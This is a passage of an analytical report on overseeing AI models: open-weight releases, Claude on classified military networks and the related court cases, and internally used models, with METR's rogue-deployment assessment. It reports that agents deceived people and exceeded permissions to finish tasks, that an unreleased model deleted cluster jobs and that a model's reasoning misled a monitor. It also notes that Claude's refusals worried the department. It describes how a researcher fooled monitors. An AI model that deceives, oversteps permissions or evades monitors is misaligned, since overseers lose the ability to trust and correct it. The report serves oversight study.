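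These arguments are strong, but most do not depend on the model being good at hacking. The hospital needs a model that reads medical notes well, and it does not need that model to be able to write an attack on a server. Security teams are an exception because they sometimes need the dangerous skill itself. For everyone else, removing that skill and publishing the rest of the model would be an attractive solution.

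### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the announcement came as fears were growing that more autonomous AI would accelerate cyberattacks.

According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public version, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

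It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the published version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the published version is much better at these tasks despite the cut.

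The share of tasks that the model failed did double, from 9.5% to 19%. That would matter to an attacker who had only three attempts, but a person running a downloaded copy can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the published model's chance of success on each one would be

1 − 0.19^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

Five attempts would then succeed about 94% of the time, more often than three attempts by the unfiltered model. The model will fail some tasks however often it tries, so extra attempts will help less than this, but an attacker can probably still make up for much of the reduction by using more computing time. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further to try to restore what Moonshot took out.

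Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is less capable in cyber work than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that releasing it therefore does not extend what AI can do. It also argues that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old code that seldom gets a security review, and that new capabilities should spread gradually.

Maier considers the argument serious but notes that the comparison relies on Moonshot's own test, which outsiders cannot check. Now that the weights are public, others can test the released model on flaws of their choosing, but they cannot test the 90.5% version, which Moonshot kept private.

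A more basic weakness is that Moonshot compares the models' abilities but leaves out monitoring. An attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors to a stronger one whose developer might suspend the account and warn the victims. A model can therefore add to the danger even if more capable ones are available.

Government tests of the earlier Kimi K3 give some independent evidence of that danger. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model's safeguards did not block offensive hacking. The news site TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM 5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small,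 weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. K3.1 Pro's higher score on Moonshot's test suggests that it could do more, although exploiting a single flaw differs from crossing a whole network.

### What can replace monitoring once the weights are out

Forkast, a news site, points out that copies of Kimi K3's weights can run on air-gapped machines, beyond anyone's central control. An air gap around a test environment protects outsiders from the agent inside. When someone runs a downloaded model on an air-gapped machine, the gap mainly prevents others from observing the user, because a person can still carry the model's output across it and use it in an attack.

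The harm from unwatched copies depends partly on how many there are. A small number can be safer than one closely watched model with millions of users. Suppose a fault causes harm once in every million sessions. A hosted model with ten million sessions a day would cause ten harmful sessions a day, for a total of 30 if the developer took three days to fix the fault. With the same fault, 1,000 private copies running ten sessions a day each would cause one harmful session every 100 days. Even if nobody fixed them, they would take more than eight years to cause 30.

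This advantage disappears if the open model becomes popular, and the calculation concerns accidents rather than deliberate attacks. Attackers have more reason than most users to choose the copy that nobody watches, so even a few copies in their hands can do serious damage.

Most of the developer's controls have some counterpart after release, usually in someone else's hands.

| Control over a hosted model | What remains after anyone can download it |
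|---|---|
| Classify requests and review actions | Whoever runs a copy can do this, or switch it off |
| Keep logs and link accounts | A hosting company can do this for its own customers |
| Suspend a user | A hosting company can, but the user can go elsewhere |
| Update the safeguards | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies stay the same |
| Withdraw the model | Nobody can |

Hosting companies are important because the largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many users will rent that capacity, and the hosting company could keep logs and suspend abusers.

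Hosting companies have little commercial reason to monitor their customers. Cisco Talos recommends some of them because they add no refusals of their own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls on governments to require hosting services, developers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI competes with open-weight developers and might gain from rules that made their models more expensive to run. But a legal duty would solve the problem that no host wants to be the first to monitor its customers. It would not reach a group that owned its own chips; only controls on the chips themselves could.

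A licence is even weaker. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive one to the earlier model. A licence can influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it has little effect on criminals nobody can identify.

Since no one can recall published weights, the most useful checks come before publication. A developer could host a model for several months, study how people misuse it and then decide whether to release the weights. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available in its own apps first but published the weights less than two weeks later. That leaves little time for outside tests and may be too short to notice spies who make each request look harmless.

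After a model is released for download, the organisations under attack have to do most of the monitoring themselves. They can watch their own networks for intruders whichever model the intruders use, but they will see an attack only once it has reached them. OpenAI argues that defenders currently have a brief window to find and repair flaws before powerful hacking tools become widely available. A three-month gap between the best hosted models and the best downloadable ones would give them some of that time, though it would mainly help those who repair their systems quickly.

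## AI on classified military networks

A model on a classified network can be as hard for its developer to monitor as one whose weights are public. The main difference is that the developer knows who has the model and has usually set terms for its use. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) went to court after failing to agree on those terms. OpenAI agreed to supply the department under an arrangement that OpenAI says lets it check how the military uses its models.

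### What isolation from the developer removes

Governments keep classified networks separate from the public internet to prevent spying and leaks. Using a model hosted by its developer would defeat that purpose, because the requests sent to the developer could reveal a planned attack or an informant's identity. The military therefore runs the model on its own network without giving the developer access.

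According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in Washington, the company has no access to Claude once the department deploys it in classified settings. It cannot see how people use the model and has no technical means to disable or change it. Axios described this as the lack of a "kill switch".

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling, Anthropic trains a separate family of models, called Claude Gov, for national-security customers. It gives a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department then test the model before anyone uses it in operations. After that, the model does not change. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and must train a replacement to make any improvement. Claude Gov includes a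 limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its agreement in February 2026. It would supply its models only through the cloud, run the safeguards itself and involve staff with security clearances. It also claimed it could independently verify whether the department kept to OpenAI's limits on use. Such checks are more feasible when the model runs in a data centre, rather than on devices such as drones, because the safeguards can run alongside it.

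| | Claude on classified networks | OpenAI's models, as OpenAI describes the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Contractors' platforms and department systems | In the cloud only |
| Safeguards after deployment | The model's training and a monitor that only records | Safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| The developer's view of use | None | Through its safeguards and cleared staff |
| How the developer would learn of a breach | Someone would have to tell it | Its own verification |

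Cutting a military model off from the internet protects bystanders online, but not people within range of the weapons it may help to direct. In the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that someone could deploy Claude to identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch a weapon. A mistaken strike does harm on first contact, and no monitor can reverse it.

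Isolation from the developer also makes it harder to correct faults discovered late. Anthropic took months to discover that its models had attacked real companies during tests, even though it held the records. If it found a similar fault in a model on a classified network, it could warn the department and offer a replacement, but it could not search the military's records for earlier incidents or switch the model off. However, if the model never changes, the department's earlier test results still apply to it.

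### From contract to blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

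That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

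On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials, in a strategy document, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the document's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that Claude endangers national security, while using the Act implies that Claude is essential to it.

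Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and the department's components had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On the morning of March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and telling him "I think we are very close here".

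Hegseth had relied on two laws that send disputes to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington. In March, the San Francisco court temporarily blocked the measures before it. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges were unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

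### The San Francisco ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden "backdoors".

The government's evidence did not show how Anthropic could do this. Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access to Claude after deployment. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. The department's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its authority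 under the law it had relied on.

Her ruling strongly supports Anthropic's account of its access, because the government had a strong incentive to produce contrary evidence and did not. It doesn't establish that Claude has no hidden faults. Anthropic shapes the model during training, and tests before deployment may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

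On September 25, the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority relied on what Anthropic does before it delivers Claude, so it did not need to find that the company could access a military network. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation that was under way at the time, which had left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down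 unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

The majority also rejected the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its opinions. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas accepted that the company's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still awarded it a contract. The department acted against Anthropic only after the company rejected a term that officials considered essential. On due process, the majority held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

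Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorise the department's action, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. At the same hearing, Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box".

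The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results. The law in the San Francisco case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. If "manipulate" includes openly training a model to refuse some tasks, the Act can cover a company that wishes the country no harm. If the word takes its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously", which come before it in the same list, Anthropic's published restrictions seem much less like what Congress meant to cover.

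Anthropic cites the Act's history to support the narrower reading. Congress's recent examples of threats were a Russian antivirus company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence and Chinese telecommunications firms suspected of enabling espionage. Anthropic also points out that a real saboteur would have accepted the department's terms and said nothing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

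The two incidents behind the majority's concern look less serious in the San Francisco record. The refusals that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation arose from a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software contractor. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, the department had reason to worry about a refusal at a critical moment, and isolation from the developer makes refusals harder to fix. Anthropic could correct the problem at the health agency because it learned of the refusals. On a classified network, the military would have to report the refusal,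 and a lasting fix might require a new model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling against the wider federal ban protects Anthropic's business elsewhere.

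### When the developer's access is itself the danger

The department argues that a link that lets a company inspect requests also gives an enemy a way to steal them, and that a remote off switch could fail or be used by the wrong people. It also argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, also insisted that the military have full access and operational control.

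These are good reasons to keep a company from switching off a model during a battle, but weaker reasons to remove a written prohibition that the company cannot enforce. Michael gave one example closer to a veto. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a prohibition. If he described the offer correctly, it would be unworkable in an emergency. But it concerned an exception to the two prohibitions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

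The developers argue that a limit is only a promise if nobody can check whether it is being followed. For example, to show the courts that it could not sabotage Claude, Anthropic had to stress that it could not see or stop anything the military did with the model. It therefore could not have told the public whether the department was respecting the two prohibitions.

An unenforceable promise can still have some effect, because military lawyers may tell officers to follow the contract and an employee who sees a violation can cite a specific rule. But a promise works best when the people who made it intend to keep it, and the department had made clear that it did not want to be bound by these two.

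OpenAI's agreement is hard to reconcile with the department's stated fear of vendor access. A company that runs safeguards on a live military system can more easily watch or interfere than one that hands over a finished model and leaves. If continuing access were the deciding concern, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried the department more than Anthropic's. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, which would be consistent with Lin's finding about why it turned against Anthropic. Or the safeguards may be unable to block anything important, in which case OpenAI has less control than its description suggests.

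A system can let people monitor a model without letting them alter it. Claude Gov's monitor already records scores but cannot change what the model does. If a trusted person inside the network read those scores, the military would gain a check on misuse without giving anyone outside a way to interrupt an operation. Placing monitors inside a sealed test environment follows the same idea. Whom to appoint remains unresolved, because the department controls access to the network and may also be the party that breaks the rules.

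### Who else could watch

Military operators are well placed to notice when a model refuses a request or gives an obviously wrong answer, and they can stop using it without asking anyone outside. Subtle errors are harder to notice, especially if operators trust the model and have little time to check its work.

Operators are a much less reliable check on misuse by their own organisation. Suppose the military used a model to search the communications of millions of Americans. An analyst might see only a small part of the work and have no reason to think it unlawful. The model would also replace many of the people who would once have done the searching, any of whom might have objected or reported it.

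The department's testers have technical access that Anthropic lacks. Before deployment, they compare the model's behaviour on realistic prompts with earlier results and with human answers. These tests can detect unreliable behaviour but cannot show how people will later use a reliable model.

Contractors see some of that use because the models run on their platforms. The overseas operation became an issue because an Anthropic executive raised it with a contractor. Michael's memorandum then listed Anthropic's questioning of the operation as a reason to consider the company a greater risk. Whatever the executive meant, other suppliers could reasonably conclude that they may lose their contracts if they ask how the military uses their products. That would make an informal source of warnings less useful.

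The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can examine classified records and question staff. The office is probably the strongest existing check because it is already inside the classified boundary and has auditors who can work on secret programmes. But the law lets the secretary stop an audit or investigation to protect national security, with notice to Congress. Inspectors also usually work after the fact, so they are more likely to find a pattern of misuse than to prevent a single bad strike.

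An inspector would mainly check whether the department had obeyed the law and its own rules. Amodei objected that some surveillance could be lawful but still dangerous, because the law had not caught up with AI. Under an "all lawful uses" contract with no other limits, an inspector could find widespread surveillance and have no violation to report because it was legal.

Congress could change that law, and its committees can hold classified hearings and refuse to fund a programme. But legislators depend heavily on what the department tells them. In this case, Hegseth wrote to several committees when he designated Anthropic a risk, but Lin found that his letters did not describe what milder measures the department had considered. The law allowed the designation only if milder measures were not reasonably available, so the committees lacked a basic fact they needed to judge the designation.

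Outside evaluators with security clearances could combine technical skill with some independence. The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting its facility and staff Top Secret clearance, and a developer can replace its models several times in that period, so governments would have to clear a standing group of evaluators in advance. The evaluators would also need an explicit right to inspect particular systems and logs, because a clearance doesn't entitle its holder to see everything. Anthropic had cleared staff and still could not see how the department used Claude.

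The lawsuits have already revealed that Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read. But these details came out only because the department blacklisted a supplier that was willing to sue. A supplier that kept its contract would have little reason to disclose such details.

### Whether outsiders can assess OpenAI's claim

Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He runs a competitor and wrote it just after losing the department's business, so his opinion is not strong evidence. But his criticism raises the right question, which is what OpenAI would need to be able to do for its claim to be true.

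First, OpenAI's safeguards would have to cover all the relevant use. If a contractor's software removed names and locations before sending text to the model, or split one large search into thousands of small ones, the safeguards might not detect anything unusual. Cleared staff would then need permission to examine what the safeguards flagged, including in programmes closed to most people with clearances. They would also have to understand the context, because a request to sort 10,000 messages looks much the same whether the messages came from foreign soldiers or from Americans whose data the government bought. Finally, OpenAI would need to be able to respond to a violation, such as by suspending service or reporting the violation to someone with authority over the department.

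The chance of confirming a given violation is roughly the product of the first three steps:

P(confirm) = P(flag) × P(access | flag) × P(judge correctly | access)

In a hypothetical case, safeguards flag 90% of violations, staff are allowed to examine half of those, and they judge half of the cases they examine correctly. The chance of correctly identifying a violation is then only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%. Even with a good classifier, staff cannot properly assess flagged cases if they are not allowed to see the evidence.

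This also affects how much reassurance people should take from silence. Imagine an outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance that the department is breaking a limit. If OpenAI would announce any violation it confirmed and never raised a false alarm, hearing nothing should reduce that estimate only slightly:

0.2 × 0.775 ÷ (0.2 × 0.775 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

If secrecy rules prevented OpenAI from announcing a violation, its silence would not justify any reduction, however good its monitoring was.

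Singh and colleagues propose grading a claim by the weakest evidence it needs. OpenAI's description is some evidence that it intends to run safeguards and involve cleared staff. The public has no independent evidence about how much of the military's use these measures cover, what staff may examine, or what happens after they find a problem. The claim that OpenAI can verify its limits therefore gets the grade "absent". The claim could still be true, since OpenAI may know much more than it can publish. Its arrangement also offers at least a possible way to detect misuse that Anthropic's lacked.

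Outsiders could learn more about the monitoring without seeing military secrets. An evaluator with security clearance could submit forbidden but harmless requests through the department's normal systems, without warning OpenAI's monitoring staff, and count how many the staff reported. Publishing the result, such as 45 of 50 requests reported, would reveal nothing about real operations. The evaluator could also state publicly whether the staff have access to every system that uses the model and whether the department has ever refused them evidence. METR's and Redwood's investigators similarly reported whether OpenAI's redactions had affected their conclusions about the July attack. The department would have to agree to the test, and the evaluator would need a guarantee that it could publish an unfavourable result.

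## Models used only inside the company that built them

When a company deploys a model internally, it has all the records of how the model is used, while outsiders may not even know that the model exists. On a classified network, by contrast, the customer can see how people use the model and the developer cannot.

Companies try out new models internally before release, but some are never released. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff heavily used an unreleased model it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had found the model noticeably better for many internal tasks and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models it trains in its normal research.

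### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

A company may also hold a model back because it would be dangerous if misused. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026. It first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own infrastructure, according to the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and test results. Anthropic had never done such a review before internal use. Outsiders learned of the model about a month later through a data leak, which Fortune (2026) reported on March 26.

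On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would share Mythos Preview with selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had a model that could find them.

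Releasing a model to fewer people greatly reduces the number who might misuse it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. A model with ten million users would have about 100 attackers, while a model with 5,000 users would have an expected 0.05, and vetting should lower that further. Anthropic could therefore reasonably accept much less outside use in exchange for time to repair software.

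When a company restricts access to a model, fewer people can study it. Government bodies and other outside groups tested Mythos Preview for several dangers, including hacking and loss of control, but Anthropic chose who received access. Anthropic also acknowledges that it often learns of strange behaviour in its released models from customers' ratings, emails and social media posts. A model with a few dozen corporate customers produces far fewer such reports.

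The restriction lasted only until June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It was a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biological work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Vetted users received Mythos 5, which had some of Fable 5's safeguards removed. Anthropic acknowledged that general release had created new ways for harm to arise.

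### Few users with access to a great deal

A model with few users can still do a lot of damage if those users give it access to important systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff using Mythos Preview to write code, produce training data and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The model could not manage access controls, but staff occasionally gave it relatively sensitive access. It had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about, such as hiding weaknesses in code, tampering with a successor's training data or copying its weights to an outside server.

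Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model so far, but also judged it riskier than any earlier one because it was more capable and staff let it work more independently. Anthropic still rated the overall risk "very low". In August, after the summer's cybersecurity incidents, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low".

An internal mistake can also reach outsiders through the company's products. Suppose agents make 10,000 code changes a month, one in every 1,000 contains a harmful flaw, and reviewers catch 95% of the flaws. About six flaws a year would get through (10 a month × 0.05 missed × 12 months). If the code runs in a product with millions of customers, a flaw could affect all of them, even if few employees use the model.

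Anthropic's internal monitoring did not always bring accidents to a person's attention. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's computing clusters. Software flagged the relevant exchanges, but a second stage, designed to select the most serious dangers for human review, did not pass them on. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another problem from the company's August report: unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

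Settings meant for internal use can reach far more people than a company's own staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the usual filters against biological weapons work. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the record of flagged exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled people seeking to make known weapons. For about eleven months, nobody would have received an alert if a contractor had sought help with such a weapon, though this isn't evidence that anyone did. Investigators could still search the raw transcripts afterwards.

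### METR's assessment of agents at four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which is a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

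For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested AI agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to the report, the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

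METR based its assessment of motive mainly on past incidents and on what the companies' training rewarded. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power. But Anthropic thinks an agent without that ambition might still start a rogue deployment, merely to get around a permission or usage limit that was slowing its work.

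Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. In Anthropic's later tests, the monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks that models had devised, but almost none that used the researcher's best strategy. METR still thought current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems. Monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

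METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the company looking for the problem. In July, OpenAI took about 12 days to notice that its test agents were back online, though they were part of an authorised test and so weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense. Mythos 5's reasoning was later found to have misled a monitor about whether the model's targets were real, which also weakens METR's argument from written reasoning.

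Anthropic has another reason to expect that it would notice an internal attack. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

P(one attack) = n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. Anthropic infers that the model would probably either never attack or attack at least twice, which would give monitors another chance to catch it. But this inference counts the cases with no attack as successes. With the same p, a model that attacks at all attacks only once about 58% of the time, and that share rises as p falls. The argument is therefore little reassurance about a rare attack that does all its damage at once.

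METR's approach improves on reviewing each model when a company releases it, because it covers models that staff are already using. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on May 8, assessed Anthropic's February argument about the risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research. It found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of staff. The review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by the time it was published, Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks.

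### Secrecy and concentrated power

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research had warned about such gaps a year earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that a model able to do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a research tool than as a product. Selling it would also let competitors use it. Both are reasons for the leading company to keep the model in-house, where it could help build a better successor that does even more of the research.

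To show how fast this could go, they assume that better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If AI researchers raised that factor to nine, a year's progress at the old pace would take t years, where

9^t = 3, so t = 0.5

The report describes this as tripling the rate of progress, though making a year's progress in six months only doubles it. The calculation is an illustration, since it assumes the improvement it is meant to explore. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which could slow the process or favour companies with the most chips.

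Stix and colleagues see two main dangers. A model might scheme, covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and use its place in the research process to gain resources or sabotage safety work. Or the company's leaders might gain great economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. Progress from better software would not require the large hardware purchases that outsiders can now observe. A small group could also use AI for work that once needed many willing people, which would remove a traditional obstacle to a coup.

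The evidence for the prediction that companies will keep their best models to themselves is mixed. The report notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a voice model for more than a year, but acknowledges that public evidence is limited. Anthropic publicly released a Mythos-class model about three and a half months after its staff began using Mythos Preview, so companies evidently still want the revenue. Model 2 fits the prediction better, but Anthropic's explanation that it was an exploratory model is also plausible.

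Stix and colleagues want companies to share information about internal models, including their abilities and test results, with selected government agencies before staff start using the models. An official could then learn that a model finds flaws in every major browser without receiving the model. One reply to Apollo's concern is that releasing models sooner for outsiders to study would spread dangerous abilities. This is a strong argument against early public release, which Stix and colleagues don't call for. A public release of Mythos Preview without adequate safeguards, for example, would have given attackers the same help as defenders.

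They also recommend limits on which employees may use a model and for what, enforced by new oversight bodies inside the company. These limits would help against careless staff and some misbehaving agents, but much less against company leaders who misuse the model, because leaders can often replace the people who oversee them. Protection against misuse by leaders has to include someone outside the company.

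### Security against theft

Keeping a model in-house protects the public only if nobody steals it. RAND, a research organisation, warns that anyone who stole a model's weights could exploit them directly. The developer would have no more control over the stolen copy than over a downloaded open-weight model.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a company could withstand. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and at level 2, professional criminals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 protects against organised cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 4 against ordinary operations by the most capable states. A company at level 5 could withstand a leading state that had made stealing the weights a top priority. Irregular, a testing company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct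 methods of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its security programme was meant to stop most non-state attackers. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack. The limited release of Mythos Preview therefore kept the model from ordinary criminals more reliably than from a foreign intelligence service.

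At level 5, Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Speed limits are useful because weights are so large. Copying two terabytes takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second, but about 18.5 days at ten megabits per second. At the slower speed, even a slow investigation might catch the thief before the copy was complete. The limit would do little to protect a training method, because ten megabytes of code would still leave in eight seconds.

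These precautions can also keep evaluators out. An isolated network prevents them from testing a model remotely, and a rule allowing only approved software may exclude their tools. They may have to work on site and leave their records behind. A company could also cite security to avoid an embarrassing inspection, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was real.

Evaluators seldom need a copy of the weights, though. They can learn a lot by giving a model tasks and reading its reasoning, and company staff can run more invasive experiments while evaluators watch. METR's researcher tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company. Anthropic also planned to let some outside reviewers see text it had removed from its public risk report and comment on whether the removals were justified. Both arrangements give outsiders some access while protecting secrets, but they depend on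 the company's consent.

### What state laws add

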